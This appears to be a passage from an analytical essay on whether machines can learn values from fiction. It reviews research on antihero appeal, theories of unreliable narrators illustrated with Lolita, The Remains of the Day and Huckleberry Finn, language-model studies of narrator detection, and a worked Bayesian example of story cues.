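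Other studies also found that moral approval isn't essential to enjoying antiheroes. Janicke and Raney cite a 2009 experiment in which identification with the antihero predicted enjoyment, but moral judgment of his behavior did not. From three studies in *Exploring How We Enjoy Antihero Narratives* (2012), Shafer and Raney concluded that moral judgment may matter less to enjoyment than Zillmann's theory predicts. They also found that seeing one antihero story changes how people respond to similar ones, and that cues encouraging moral disengagement affect enjoyment.

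Most of these researchers want to explain enjoyment, but it is the least useful response for teaching a machine how to behave. It is also probably the easiest to collect, since streaming services and review sites record what people watch and how they rate it. A machine trained on such data would learn what entertains people, and the *24* study suggests that a shooting can do that even when they don't think it was right.

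### The same act by a different-looking character

To test whether being the hero changes how people judge an act, experimenters need to keep the act the same and change only the character. *Character Gender and Disposition Formation in Narratives* reports an experiment that comes close to this, with a final sample of 270 students. Each student first saw a picture of a character. The heroic version had a relaxed expression, lighter clothes and brown or blond hair, and the villainous version had a stern expression, a facial scar, black clothes and black hair. The students rated how moral the character seemed, for example how likely the character was to treat people equally.

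The students then read that a runaway trolley was about to kill five workers. The character could pull a lever to divert it onto a track where it would kill only one. In half the stories the character pulled the lever, and in the other half the character did nothing. Most people consider pulling the lever the more moral choice. The students rated how right or wrong the behavior was, and then rated the character again.

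The character's looks strongly affected first ratings of the character, which averaged 4.48 out of 7 for the heroic version and 3.20 for the villainous one. But looks had no significant effect on approval of the act. Approval depended on what the character did, averaging 4.99 for pulling the lever and 3.85 for doing nothing. It strongly predicted the final rating of the character, with a coefficient of 0.57. For male characters, the first impression had no significant effect on the final rating.

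An earlier experiment with the same trolley story found that people's opinion of the character affected their opinion of the act. A second experiment found no effect, so two of the three experiments suggest that people can judge the choice separately from the character. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a machine on human judgments, because it suggests asking people about acts instead of characters.

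The experiment doesn't quite test Riedl's assumption. The experimenters varied whether the protagonist looked like a hero, but the scarred figure in black is the protagonist of the trolley story just as much as the friendly-looking one is. A more direct test would put the same act into two versions of a story, one following the person who does it and the other following someone trying to stop it.

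The experimenters also varied the character's gender. The choice at the lever affected approval more when the character was a woman, with a coefficient of 0.65 for women and 0.39 for men. This partly fits Clavel-Vazquez's view that audiences are harder on rough heroines than on rough heroes, but women also got more credit for the better choice.

### Confiding in the audience, and a torturer who goes blind

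A storyteller can also make a character more appealing by having the character speak to the audience, as Frank Underwood does in *House of Cards*. *A penchant for the immoral* (Oliver, Bilandzic and colleagues, 2019) tested this in two experiments, one with that series and one with a written story. When the main character addressed them directly, people felt more complicit and more as if they were interacting with the character. Those feelings predicted stronger identification with the character, and people who identified more generally liked the character more, however moral or immoral the character was.

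Only the first of these effects was found by comparing the versions. The connections with identification and liking are correlations, so they may partly reflect differences in how much people enjoy being addressed by a crooked politician. But if direct address does increase liking, a machine trained on how much audiences like characters could learn to treat a murderer as a better example to follow when he speaks to the audience.

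Salgaro, Wagner and Menninghaus (2021), in *A good, a bad, and an evil character*, had participants read about 2,400 words from the opening of José Saramago's novel *Blindness*, in which a man suddenly goes blind while waiting at a traffic light. The excerpt was the same for everyone except for some 60 words about the man's past. In one version he is a doctor who saved many patients in an African hospital. In another he worked in an Egyptian secret service prison and was involved in torture. In the third he is a doctor who killed prisoners in a concentration camp during the Second World War.

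Readers had as much sympathy for the torturer as for the doctor who saved lives, and they found the torturer's version more suspenseful, captivating and entertaining. They had less sympathy for the concentration camp doctor but empathized with him as much as with the other two.

Presumably readers didn't think torture was acceptable. The man is in trouble, and the torture happened long ago and takes up only a few words. As Salgaro and colleagues acknowledge, a crime that readers witness would probably affect them more. In a 2012 experiment they discuss, readers preferred good characters to bad and morally mixed ones, but its stories also differed in many other ways. Still, a machine that used sympathy as a proxy for moral approval would give a torturer the same score as a man who saved lives.

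### What misconduct costs a character

Audiences still care how characters behave. In *The Gordian Knot of Disposition Theory*, Grizzard, Huang and Ahn (2019) examined how far people can like a character independently of the character's morality. According to Grabmeier (2019), in the Ohio State University article *Even today, we want our heroes to know right from wrong*, the researchers asked 262 students to think of a hero, an antihero or a villain whom they either really liked or really disliked. This made six groups, and some students had to think of a hero they disliked or a villain they liked. The students then rated their character's likability and morality from 1 to 7.

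Grizzard and colleagues found that students rated liked characters as more moral than disliked characters of the same type, whether heroes, antiheroes or villains. The type of character also affected liking, and ratings of liking and morality predicted each other. This relationship was hardest to predict for antiheroes.

This is good evidence that liking and perceived morality go together, but it doesn't show which comes first. Telling students to name a character they like affects which character they name without changing how they feel about any character. A student who needs a likable villain might pick one with a conscience, as Zillmann would expect. Another might pick the Joker and then rate him as less wicked because he is fun to watch, as Raney would expect. Students named the Joker and Voldemort both as villains they liked and as villains they disliked, so both explanations remain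 possible.

Also, the students rated the characters as people, not their specific actions. A villain can be more moral than other villains and still do very little that anyone should copy.

A 2014 experiment by Bowman, Roman and Knoster, described by Grall, gives better evidence about cause and effect because it changed what a popular hero did. Participants read a story in which Spider-Man either helps a child or kills a defeated, unarmed criminal. Some also read his usual origin story, in which he lets a burglar escape and the burglar kills his Uncle Ben. Others read a darker one, in which he tries to rob a bank, loses control of his powers and kills Uncle Ben himself. The table shows how much their liking for him changed.

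| | Helps a child | Kills the criminal |
|---|---|---|
| Usual origin | −0.50 | −1.48 |
| Darker origin | −1.03 | −1.90 |

The hero was least popular when he had the darker origin and also committed the new killing. Bowman and colleagues had expected that origin to reduce the effect of the killing by making him a more complex character. Although he was an established hero, the killing lowered his popularity by almost a full point with the usual origin and by nearly as much with the darker one. Grall suggests that people can attribute one bad act to circumstances but start to blame the person after a second.

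*The Impact of Moral Expectancy Violations*, a study of a film franchise, likewise found that immoral behavior weakened viewers' bonds with characters. Viewers' bond with the main villain grew stronger when he behaved better than they expected. But their bond with the main hero weakened when he behaved either worse or better than expected. A machine that tried to maximize people's attachment to a hero might therefore learn not to behave better than people expect.

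Evidence that liking changes moral judgment is mixed. In a bachelor's thesis, *The dynamics of moral judgment and emotional disposition regarding characters in narrative fiction*, Ellinghaus (2012) showed people different scenes to influence how they felt about a film character, then a scene in which the character does something questionable. As Raney would predict, people formed feelings about the character without making a moral judgment first, and they found ways to justify the questionable act. But their feelings had no detectable effect on how they judged the act morally.

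Matthews (2019), at Ohio State University, found a bias in favor of heroes in a series of three studies. The size of the bias depended on how serious the wrongdoing was, and the effect of seriousness differed between heroes and average people. If this is right, subtracting a fixed amount from every hero's ratings would not correct for the bias.

### Taking sides

Audiences also judge characters in relation to each other. Grizzard told Grabmeier that viewers root for Walter White because the other characters are worse, and Carroll gives the same explanation for Tony Soprano. *The Impact of Comparative Moral Superiority on Protagonist Appeal* (2024) examines protagonists who are sometimes immoral, in two studies with real-world settings and two with fictional ones. In both settings, a protagonist's appeal depended on the combination of their moral and immoral acts. A machine that learned only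 that people find a protagonist appealing therefore couldn't determine from that which acts to copy.

The comparison can also distort how people see the other characters. Ohio State University's *Grizzard on Narratives, Characters and Media Theories* (2020) summarizes a paper by Grizzard and Joe Francemone, which found that viewers' opinion of one character influences their opinion of others. In *Matthew Grizzard*, an Ohio State interview, Grizzard says that if he likes one character from the start, he will be inclined to dislike that character's rival, think the rival less moral and judge the rival's misdeeds more harshly. He will also see the favorite's actions as more moral.

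If audiences usually take the protagonist's side early, they will tend to overrate the protagonist's conduct and underrate that of the antagonist, who is by definition the protagonist's rival. Surveys could then show a large gap in approval even if the two behaved equally well. This is a serious problem for the comparative reading of Riedl's conclusion, that audiences approve of protagonists' conduct more than other characters' conduct.

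### Whose reactions, and to what question

The obvious remedy is to ask people about individual acts, preferably without telling them who the hero is, though the answers would still depend on who was asked. Before the students in Krakowiak and Tsay's study read about Craig, they rated general statements, such as that it is all right to fight to protect your friends. Those who accepted more of these also excused Craig more. The coefficient was 0.49, higher than the one between excusing him and liking him.

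*Modeling the antihero narrative enjoyment process* found something similar among 234 people who each watched one of three antihero films. Viewers more willing to accept violence in general showed more moral disengagement, which predicted identification and liking, which in turn predicted enjoyment. A machine trained on these viewers' reactions would learn partly about the films and partly about the viewers' tolerance for violence. Riedl wants machines to learn from a whole culture, but many of the participants in these experiments are university students. In the Everest study, the average age was 19 and 72 percent were women.

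People who agree that a character acted rightly might not want a machine to do the same. Someone could think that Jack Bauer was justified in shooting the man he believed had killed his daughter, and still not want a robot that shoots people it believes to be murderers. Krakowiak and Tsay's statement about admiring Craig is closer to a question about imitation than most, but people can admire a mountaineer without wanting to climb Everest. To find out which acts people want a machine to copy, researchers would have to ask them what the machine should do in the situations where it will work.

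## Narrators whose judgments the work does not share

A machine could look for praise and blame in the stories themselves instead of asking an audience. Storytellers call people honest, cruel or brave, and a program can easily find such words. But it would badly misread Ambrose Bierce's "Oil of Dog" (1911), an example in Shen's handbook entry *Unreliability*. The narrator recalls how, as a boy, he helped his "honest" mother throw babies into a river, which he supposes nature had provided for the purpose. Bierce is joking, and few readers would think he recommends this, but the program would record that an honest woman disposes of babies in a river.

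### The narrator and the implied author

The critic Wayne Booth introduced the standard vocabulary for such cases in *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961). The narrator is whoever tells the story, and the implied author is the set of values and judgments that a reader infers from the text. Booth calls a narrator reliable if he "speaks for or acts in accordance with the norms of the work", meaning the implied author's norms, and unreliable if he does not. Bierce's narrator is unreliable because he thinks his mother is honest, a judgment the implied author plainly does not share. *Revisiting 'Third-Person' Narrative Unreliability* (Álvarez-Amorós, 2021) describes Booth's idea of unreliability as a factual or ideological discrepancy between the narrator's account and the author's unstated version.

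A narrator can be reliable in Booth's sense and still be wrong, as when a bigot writes a sincere novel whose narrator shares his views. A machine that could detect every unreliable narrator could better identify what works endorse, but it would still need a way to select which works to learn from.

The implied author is also distinct from the person who wrote the book. Schmid (2013), in *Implied Author*, observes that Dostoevsky's late novels show a remarkable understanding of ideologies he attacked as a journalist, and that Tolstoy was less convinced of many of his ideas than his late works suggest. This complicates Riedl's premise that storytellers put the values they cherish into their protagonists, since the values a reader infers from a novel may not be the ones its writer lived by. Schmid also lists objections to the concept, and the most awkward for an engineer is that neither Booth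 nor his followers have shown how to identify a text's implied author.

### Wrong about facts, meanings or values

James Phelan, a narrative theorist at Ohio State University, distinguishes six kinds of unreliable narration. Narrators report events, interpret them and evaluate them, and they can do each of these either wrongly or correctly but incompletely.

| | The narrator gets it wrong | The narrator doesn't go far enough |
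|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Misreporting: he says the neighbor gave it away, which is false | Underreporting: he leaves out that his brother hit the neighbor |
| Interpreting | Misreading: he takes the neighbor's shouts for a cheerful goodbye | Underreading: he sees that the neighbor is annoyed but not that he is frightened |
| Evaluating | Misevaluating: he thinks his brother did a fine thing | Underregarding: he thinks it was a little naughty |

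The kinds of unreliability often occur separately. Phelan (2025), in *Narration as Characterization in First-Person Realist Fiction*, discusses Nadine Gordimer's story "Homage", whose narrator is a hired assassin. He shoots a politician in front of the man's wife and comments that she "made the mistake of dropping on her knees to him" before she looked to see who had fired. Phelan considers the report of the shooting accurate. The assassin reveals his flawed values by calling a woman's concern for her dying husband a "mistake".

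Misevaluating matters most to a machine that learns values. The machine doesn't need to treat the politician as real, so false reports about him do little harm in themselves. But it does collect the narrator's judgments, and a bad judgment may come with a consistent and truthful account that gives no sign of the problem. Errors of fact do matter to a machine that judges the events itself, because the theft looks milder than it was if the boy leaves out the blow. But such a machine must already have some way of judging thefts.

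It would be too crude for a machine to ignore everything narrators think. Phelan believes that the narrator of *A Farewell to Arms*, a callow young ambulance officer, voices Hemingway's own beliefs about the gap between the rhetoric and the reality of war. A machine that discounted the narrator's opinions would miss what the novel offers on the subject. Phelan treats reliability as a continuum in *Reliable, Unreliable, and Deficient Narration*, and even a single narrator may move along it.

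### Whose standard?

Booth and Phelan think that authors create unreliability on purpose, and that readers either notice it or miss it. The German theorist Ansgar Nünning disagrees. In *Reconceptualizing the Theory and Generic Scope of Unreliable Narration*, he complains that defining an unreliable narrator by reference to something as elusive as the implied author "sets the fox to keep the geese". He looks instead at how critics judge narrators. William Riggan, who wrote a book on unreliable narrators, measures them against "normal moral standards" and "human decency", which in practice means Riggan's own idea of them. Nünning concludes that a narrator seems unreliable when the narrator's view of the world is too far from the reader's, and gives the example of a pederast, who would find nothing wrong with *Lolita*.

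Tamar Yacobi likewise treats unreliability as a hypothesis that readers adopt to make sense of something odd. According to Shen, Yacobi thinks readers have four alternatives to it. Faced with Bierce's honest mother, a reader could blame the narrator's values, or decide instead that the author made a mistake, that black comedy works this way, that people in the story's world see nothing wrong with throwing away babies, or that the oddity serves some artistic purpose. A machine that attributed the oddity to the story's world would learn something about an imaginary world, while one that attributed it to the narrator's values would learn that the implied author disapproves.

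Shen replies that Yacobi and Nünning both fall back on Booth's approach when they analyze actual stories, because they look for signals the author planted. Shen thinks a reader who finds nothing wrong with Humbert Humbert, the narrator of *Lolita*, has misread the novel. That seems right about what the novel means, but a machine has to work out the meaning from the words, and there Nünning's point is hard to avoid. He accepts that texts contain clues, such as contradictions, conflicting accounts of the same event, and gaps between what narrators preach and what they do, but he denies that these are enough without the knowledge and norms that readers bring to them.

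If he is right, a learner needs some values before it can extract any. A machine with none would have no basis for doubting a son who calls his mother honest even though she throws babies into rivers. Booth's view reduces this difficulty without removing it, since the machine wouldn't have to share the values of Bierce's intended readers but would still have to predict that they would be horrified.

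Riedl could answer that the machine might pick up this knowledge from other stories. Most narrators are presumably reliable about babies, and a machine that had read thousands of stories could recognize Bierce's narrator as an exception. This is a good answer for values on which nearly all storytellers agree, but it fails where most of them share the narrator's error. It also fails if the machine can't tell which narrators are the exceptions, since a shift in readers' values can change which narrators seem unreliable. Vera Nünning has studied such changes using *The Vicar of Wakefield*, an eighteenth-century novel.

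### *Lolita*

In Vladimir Nabokov's *Lolita* (1955), Humbert, a middle-aged European, marries a widow to get access to her twelve-year-old daughter, Dolores Haze, whom he calls Lolita. After a car kills the mother, he drives the girl around the United States and sexually abuses her for about two years. He is both protagonist and narrator, and the viewpoint is aligned with him throughout. Unlike a rough hero such as Tony Soprano, who depends on scenes that other people arrange for him, Humbert defends himself in his own words. *Orality and Social Memory in Vladimir Nabokov's Lolita* (2020) describes how his confiding tone and ornate language draw readers in. A machine that took him at his word would conclude that he loves Dolores, that she seduced him, and that a man with enough passion and taste may do as he likes.

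Some of the cues against Humbert are in how he argues. He keeps addressing a jury, so he has a motive to mislead. Connolly, in *The Precursors of Lolita*, notes that Humbert begs these imaginary jurors for sympathy and insults them a few pages later. Humbert also admits that he possessed not the girl but his "own creation", a fanciful Lolita with no will or consciousness, which is hard to reconcile with loving her.

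Other cues require outside knowledge. Humbert cites Edgar Allan Poe as a distinguished precedent for his desires, and Nabokov expects readers to be skeptical of the comparison. Humbert also gives Dolores Hans Christian Andersen's *The Little Mermaid*. Connolly cites Emily Collins, who argues that Humbert means the tale to suggest that the girl started it all, while Nabokov means it to show that Humbert has robbed her of her voice. Readers can see Nabokov's meaning only if they know that Andersen's mermaid loses her voice.

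The most damaging evidence against Humbert's love story is in what he himself reports. He mentions that Dolores cries every night as soon as he pretends to be asleep. After he tells her that her mother is dead, she comes to his room, and he explains that she had nowhere else to go. These facts discredit the story only for a reader who knows what it means that a child cries every night, so they are also good evidence for Nünning.

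The critic James Wood, quoted in Slap Happy Larry's *unreliable narration storytelling*, calls narrators like Humbert "reliably unreliable", because the author keeps alerting readers to their failings. Readers disagree about what those alerts imply. The Common Reader's *Lolita is not a moral test* describes an online quarrel over an old interview in which J. K. Rowling reportedly called *Lolita* a great and tragic love story. One critic thought she had missed that Humbert is unreliable, though a reader can call a book a tragic love story and still condemn the lover. Nabokov himself called Humbert a neurotic scoundrel in the foreword to another novel. A machine that came across that remark could use it, but most authors leave no such verdict on their narrators.

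Labeling Humbert unreliable and discarding all his judgments would be a mistake. Near the end, in custody for murder, he writes that if he were his own judge he would give himself at least 35 years for rape and dismiss the other charges. He condemns the rape, as the implied author surely does, but in the same sentence he dismisses the murder charge.

### *The Remains of the Day*

While Humbert mostly misevaluates, Stevens, the narrator of Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day* (1989), mostly sees and says too little. He is an English butler who, during a motoring trip in 1956, looks back on his years with Lord Darlington, an aristocrat who worked for friendlier relations with Nazi Germany.

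Stevens's elderly father works under him and has begun making mistakes. In a passage that the online bookshop Litres reproduces, Stevens thinks of them as "trivial slips" and resents the housekeeper, Miss Kenton, for her "unwarranted fuss". Later the old man dies upstairs while Stevens is serving guests at a political conference. Stevens doesn't mention being upset, but readers find out when Lord Darlington remarks that Stevens looks as though he is crying. Stevens attributes this to the strain of a hard day, and he remembers the evening with a sense of triumph.

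Stevens's worst act is to dismiss two maids, on Lord Darlington's orders, because they are Jewish. Miss Kenton protests that it is wrong. He tells her that their employer is better placed to judge such things. Over a year later, after Lord Darlington has come to regret the order, Stevens tells her that it distressed him too, and she asks why he always has to pretend.

A machine that trusted Stevens would conclude that a good servant hides his feelings and leaves moral judgment to his employer. This may be a more dangerous mistake than believing Humbert, because hardly anyone would want a machine to imitate Humbert, but a household robot has a job much like Stevens's. A robot that had learned from Stevens would dismiss the maids if its employer told it to, as he did.

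Miss Kenton's objections are one cue that Ishiguro doesn't share this view of service. Another is that Stevens tells readers he is proud to have served Lord Darlington, but has twice told strangers that he never did, once at Darlington Hall and once on his trip. At the end he reflects that he can't even claim to have made his own mistakes. None of this implies that Ishiguro despises good service. Readers can admire Stevens's careful work and still think he should have refused to dismiss anyone for being Jewish.

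The critic Daniel Schwarz thinks Stevens is imperceptive rather than unreliable, because he doesn't lie. Shen answers that an honest narrator can still be unreliable if his account is inadequate. Shen's definition is more useful for a machine, because the machine would learn the same wrong lesson whether or not the narrator was honest.

### *Huckleberry Finn*

The narrator of Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* makes the opposite mistake about himself. Huck, a poor white boy, is traveling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck has grown up believing that helping Jim means robbing Jim's owner, Miss Watson, and that people go to hell for it. He writes her a letter revealing where Jim is but can't bring himself to send it. In the passage in Kansas State University's *Huck Finn wrestles with conscience*, he says, "All right, then, I'll go to hell", and tears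 it up. He decides to "take up wickedness again" and to begin by stealing Jim out of slavery.

Huck describes events accurately but judges them wrongly. Phelan argues that Twain wants readers to fault the Christian morality Huck has absorbed, not his decision. The critic James Cox, quoted in VQR, likewise thinks this is the moment when readers morally approve of Huck. Twain's comments on an earlier episode, in which Huck meets slave hunters, support this reading. According to Humanist Perspectives' *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, he introduced public readings of that episode by explaining that "a sound heart and a deformed conscience come into collision". The philosopher Jonathan Bennett used Huck in a paper also called *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* to examine how sympathy can conflict with a bad morality.

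A machine that believed Huck would learn to report people who escape from slavery. Choosing the most common opinion wouldn't correct this, because most of the white adults in the novel would agree with him. But a machine that ignored Huck's opinions and copied his conduct would do the right thing.

| Narrator | What he does | What he thinks of it | What the work endorses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humbert | Abuses a child | Mostly excuses it, and finally condemns it | Condemning it |
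| Stevens | Dismisses two maids for being Jewish | It was his duty to obey | Miss Kenton's objection |
| Huck | Refuses to betray Jim | It was wicked | Refusing to betray Jim |

Copying the protagonist works only for Huck, and trusting the narrator works only for Humbert's late change of mind. Reversing every unreliable narrator's judgments would also fail. When a crowd tars and feathers two swindlers who have treated Huck badly, he pities them and thinks people can be awfully cruel, and Twain gives no sign of disagreeing.

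Readers' feelings about a narrator don't settle whether the work shares the narrator's judgments either. Most theorists have concentrated on unreliability that distances readers from the narrator, but Phelan has also described a kind that brings them closer. Early in *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck complains that the Widow Douglas has to "grumble a little over the victuals" before a meal, not realizing that she is saying grace. His mistake is funny and makes the custom look strange, so readers like him better for it without agreeing with him.

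### Can language models tell?

Brei, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Classifying Unreliable Narrators with Large Language Models*, made the first attempt to detect unreliable narrators automatically. They built TUNA, a dataset of 817 short first-person texts, made up of 499 excerpts from fiction, 106 blog posts, 100 hotel reviews, and 112 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Ten people with degrees in English literature labeled the texts, and at least two read each one. Their initial agreement was substantial (0.71 to 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and they settled the remaining differences by discussion.

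The labels cover three kinds of unreliability from a classification by the theorist Per Krogh Hansen:

- **Intra-narrational:** the narrator has verbal tics, such as hedging, digressing, sounding defensive or admitting to a poor memory.
- **Inter-narrational:** another character contradicts the narrator, or the narrator describes having been unreliable in the past and seems not to have changed.
- **Inter-textual:** the narrator resembles one of Riggan's four types. These are the naïf, who is blind to what is wrong, the overwrought madman, the cunning pícaro, and the clown, who turns the story around to suit himself.

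Brei and colleagues tested six language models, sometimes with examples or extra training. They scored each model by F1, which combines the share of its labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds, averaged over the categories. The table gives the best score for each task across all the kinds of text. The last column gives a rough upper limit on the score of a program that picks labels at random.

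| Kind of unreliability | Possible labels | Best F1 score (out of 100) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intra-narrational | 2 | 63.9 | 50 |
| Inter-narrational | 3 | 35.8 | 33 |
| Inter-textual | 5 | 30.8 | 20 |

The models were moderately good at detecting phrases like "it's hard to remember" and barely better than chance at detecting contradictions. One small model, Llama 3.1 8B, scored 11 to 13 on character types in the Reddit posts, compared with 18 to 29 in fiction. This is discouraging because the posters, like Humbert and Stevens, are describing their own questionable conduct.

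Higher scores wouldn't show that a model knows what a work endorses. A narrator who says "I think" too often counts as unreliable in TUNA, while Gordimer's assassin might pass the test for verbal tics if he sounded sure of himself. Brei and colleagues left out deliberate liars, in keeping with Booth's view that an unreliable narrator is typically mistaken. They also didn't use Hansen's fourth category, which Shen describes as unreliability that depends on what the reader brings to the text. Nünning thinks this kind matters most.

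A newer study, *Unreliable Narrator Framing as a Cost-effective Mechanism for Satire Explanation* (Gupta, Liu and Joshi, 2026), comes closer to testing whether models can infer an implied author's values. It used 500 articles from the American satirical site The Onion and 500 from its Australian counterpart, the Betoota Advocate. The narrators of these articles sound serious. In one, the narrator reports that a woman has paused her scrolling to declare that she will read 20 books this year, and the joke is that she obviously won't. The models had to explain what the narrator presents on the surface, what the implied author means, and how the difference produces the satire.

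Four small models with freely available weights scored between 2.5 and 3.9 out of 5 on the implied author's beliefs. They generally did better on the surface account and worse on explaining the difference between the two. They also seemed to favor particular labels. Llama and one Qwen model labeled most narrators naïfs, while Mistral labeled most of the same narrators madmen. By contrast, two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, tested on 100 of the Australian articles, scored 5.00 and 4.94 on the implied author's beliefs, and both scored 5.00 on explaining the satire.

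Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, assigned these scores, and it may have rewarded answers for using the expected vocabulary. People checked only 50 answers, all from Llama. They gave higher scores than Gemini on average, but their scores for the implied author's beliefs correlated fairly well with Gemini's. So the large gap between the small models and GPT-5.6 is probably real. Booth's theory may have contributed little to the good answers, though. When Gupta and colleagues gave the small models the same four steps without mentioning narrators, the explanations improved even more in seven of eight comparisons.

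GPT-5.6's results suggest that a current language model can overcome Nünning's problem. The model has already learned a great deal in training about what people find foolish or wrong, and it can compare the narrator's judgments with that. But every article it was given was satirical, so it didn't have to decide which ones were. A machine that reads a whole culture's fiction would have to use cues spread over Ishiguro's entire novel to work out for itself that Stevens is wrong about the maids.

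## Which features of a story do signal approval

If being the protagonist is only weak evidence that a work endorses someone's conduct, a machine could look for better evidence elsewhere in the story, such as who prospers at the end or what the other characters think. Human readers use such cues all the time, but each is sometimes misleading, so it helps to measure how reliable each one is.

### What a cue is worth

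Bayes' rule is a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. Suppose careful readers go through a body of fiction and judge whether the works approve of each act in it. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) They find 700 approved acts and 300 disapproved ones. Protagonists perform 50 percent of the approved acts and 40 percent of the disapproved ones. If the protagonist did something, the probability that the work approves of it is

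P(approved | protagonist) = (0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.35 / 0.47 ≈ 0.74

Without information about who did it, a machine would already estimate the probability at 70 percent, so adding the fact that it was the protagonist raises the estimate by only about four percentage points.

A cue's strength depends on how often it accompanies approved acts compared with disapproved ones. For protagonists the ratio is 50 to 40, which is close to even. If suffering accompanies 5 percent of the approved acts in the stories and 40 percent of the disapproved ones, the ratio is one to eight, so suffering is a much stronger cue.

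| What the machine learns | Approved acts | Disapproved acts | Probability of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 700 | 300 | 70% |
| The protagonist did it | 350 | 120 | 74% |
| Someone else did it | 350 | 180 | 66% |
| The person suffers for it | 35 | 120 | 23% |
| The person doesn't suffer for it | 665 | 180 | 79% |
| The protagonist did it and suffers for it | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| Someone else did it and suffers for it | 17 | 108 | 14% |

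In this fiction, works approve of most of what protagonists do and a smaller share of what other characters do. If we substitute the work's approval for the audience's, Riedl's conclusion would therefore be true on both its weakest and its comparative reading. A character's role would still be almost useless for judging a particular act.

The last two rows show why a machine can't weigh each cue separately and then combine the results. These rows are based on the assumption that storytellers rarely punish protagonists, who suffer for only 12 of their 120 disapproved acts. A machine that treated role and suffering as independent would put the probability for a suffering protagonist at 27 percent, but the correct figure is 60 percent.

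Real figures of this kind are scarce. In *Probing Narrative Morals*, Mitran, Wu and Piper (2025) had the language model GPT-4o identify the main characters of 2,697 folktales from 55 countries and rate how each story portrays them, from villain to hero. It rated 54.6 percent of the portrayals as positive and 26.0 percent as neutral, leaving about 19 percent negative. On a sample of 50 stories, its ratings correlated closely with people's (0.83, where 1 is perfect). The positive share is lower than one might expect for folktales. These figures aren't enough to calculate how well a character's role predicts a story's approval, because the study rated only main characters and a story can portray a character positively without approving of everything the character does.

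### Who prospers and who suffers

In the fable of the Ant and the Grasshopper, the grasshopper sings all summer while the ant stores food. When winter comes, the ant refuses to share and the grasshopper starves. In *Arguments as a new perspective on character motive in stories*, Bex, Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider this fairly typical of fables, in which disapproved behavior leads to disaster. A machine would be right to interpret the grasshopper's death as a sign of disapproval of idleness.

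Storytellers have a commercial reason to write such endings, because audiences like them. Zillmann held that viewers hope for good things to happen to characters they like, and in 2000 he developed this idea into a moral sanction theory of delight and repugnance. On this theory, viewers judge whether characters deserve their fates. They can enjoy a villain's suffering if they think he has earned it, and they dislike seeing the wicked prosper. OnFiction (2011) describes a test in which women watched a week of a soap opera and rated how moral each character was and how well things turned out for that character. The women enjoyed the show most when good characters prospered and bad ones suffered. The show's Nielsen ratings, which estimate its home audience, were also highest then.

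These findings concern what audiences enjoy, which storytellers may not always provide. *Disposition Theory in Popular Films* examined how closely popular films follow the theory because nobody had done so. The theory also gives a reason to distrust happy endings as signs of moral approval, since it predicts that audiences want rewards for characters they *like*. Viewers who like Tony Soprano, for example, may be pleased when he gets away with murder.

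People also don't necessarily want a machine to do what satisfies them in a story. Neuroscience News' *Revenge is more enjoyable than forgiveness; at least in stories* covers an experiment by Grizzard and others that compared punishments that fit the offense with excessive ones and with none at all. Forgiveness was less enjoyable than revenge, but most people would presumably still prefer a household robot that forgave them.

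In some fables, the character who behaves badly ends up better off. In "The Wolf and the Crane", a wolf with a bone stuck in his throat promises a reward to anyone who removes it. A crane puts her head in his mouth and pulls it out, but the wolf refuses to pay, on the grounds that she got her head back unharmed. A machine that treated a good outcome for a character as a sign of approval would learn from this fable to break its promises.

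Outcomes are also hard to match to particular acts. Baxter's refusal to hand over his key is the best thing he does in *The Apartment*, and he immediately loses his job over it. He wins Fran only later, when she hears what he did.

### Comments, reactions and contrasts

The narrator's comments are easier to connect with particular acts. In the parable of the Prodigal Son, a younger son takes his inheritance and wastes it on wild living. "Wastes" and "wild" express disapproval, and the rest of the parable supports that judgment. But a machine that always treated such words as reliable would also classify the mother in "Oil of Dog" as honest, because the story's unreliable narrator calls her that.

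Other characters can provide a second opinion, as Miss Kenton does when Stevens dismisses the maids. In the Prodigal Son, the second opinion is misleading. The son comes home starving, and his father holds a feast for him. His elder brother, who has worked hard on the farm all along, is unsympathetic. The brother is respectable and most people would see his point, but Bex and colleagues explain that he stands for the conventional wisdom that the parable challenges.

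The best evidence for this comes just before the parable. Luke's Gospel reports that the Pharisees and teachers of the law had been muttering about Jesus eating with sinners, and Jesus tells the story in reply. The father shares Jesus's view and the brother shares theirs. Without those lines, a machine would have much more difficulty interpreting the feast.

Storytellers also show what they approve of by contrasting two characters in the same situation, as with the ant and the grasshopper. The contrast shows that one should work in summer, but not which of the ant's other habits to copy. *Lessons Without Borders?* gives two possible morals for the fable, that hard work pays off or that those with resources should share, in which case the ant is the one who behaves badly.

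Bex and colleagues represent the fable of the ant and the grasshopper as a path through a diagram of choices, each marked with the values it promotes or demotes. If the ant gave away food, it would lose some wealth but promote generosity and save a life. By refusing, it promotes justice, on the view that idlers should get what they have earned, but the grasshopper dies. The refusal shows how the ant ranks these values, but only to someone who knows that the ant could have shared its food and which values each choice would promote or demote.

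That knowledge depends on the culture. According to Bex and colleagues, the idea that people own the food they work for is entirely alien to the Ache of South America, so an Ache listener might wonder why the grasshopper had to beg.

### Stated morals and genre

A stated moral can correct a misleading ending. *MORABLES* (Marcuzzo, Zangari and colleagues, 2025) prints the Wolf and the Crane with the moral "Expect no reward for serving the wicked". This makes clear that the wolf is wicked but leaves the crane's conduct open to judgment, since a reader could agree that she should not have expected payment and still think she was right to help.

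Many morals describe the world without approving of what they describe. *Story Morals* (Hobson, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines a story's moral as a general lesson about the world, which need not concern right and wrong. One reader in the study summed up a news article about the US budget as "Your own team can turn against you". That may be true, but it doesn't endorse turning against one's team.

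Stated morals can also go out of date. Marcuzzo and colleagues replaced the ones that reflected outdated values before using their fables to test language models, but a machine that read the old collections would learn from the original morals.

Genre affects how far a machine should trust the other cues. Raney and Bryant (2002), in *Moral Judgment and Crime Drama*, treat crime dramas as statements about justice and argue that viewers' enjoyment depends partly on whether they find those statements proper. In a detective series, the murderer's capture in the last scene is good evidence that the work condemns the murder. *The Sopranos* is also a crime drama, but a machine that expected it to work like a detective series would wrongly treat every episode in which Tony goes free as approval of his crimes.

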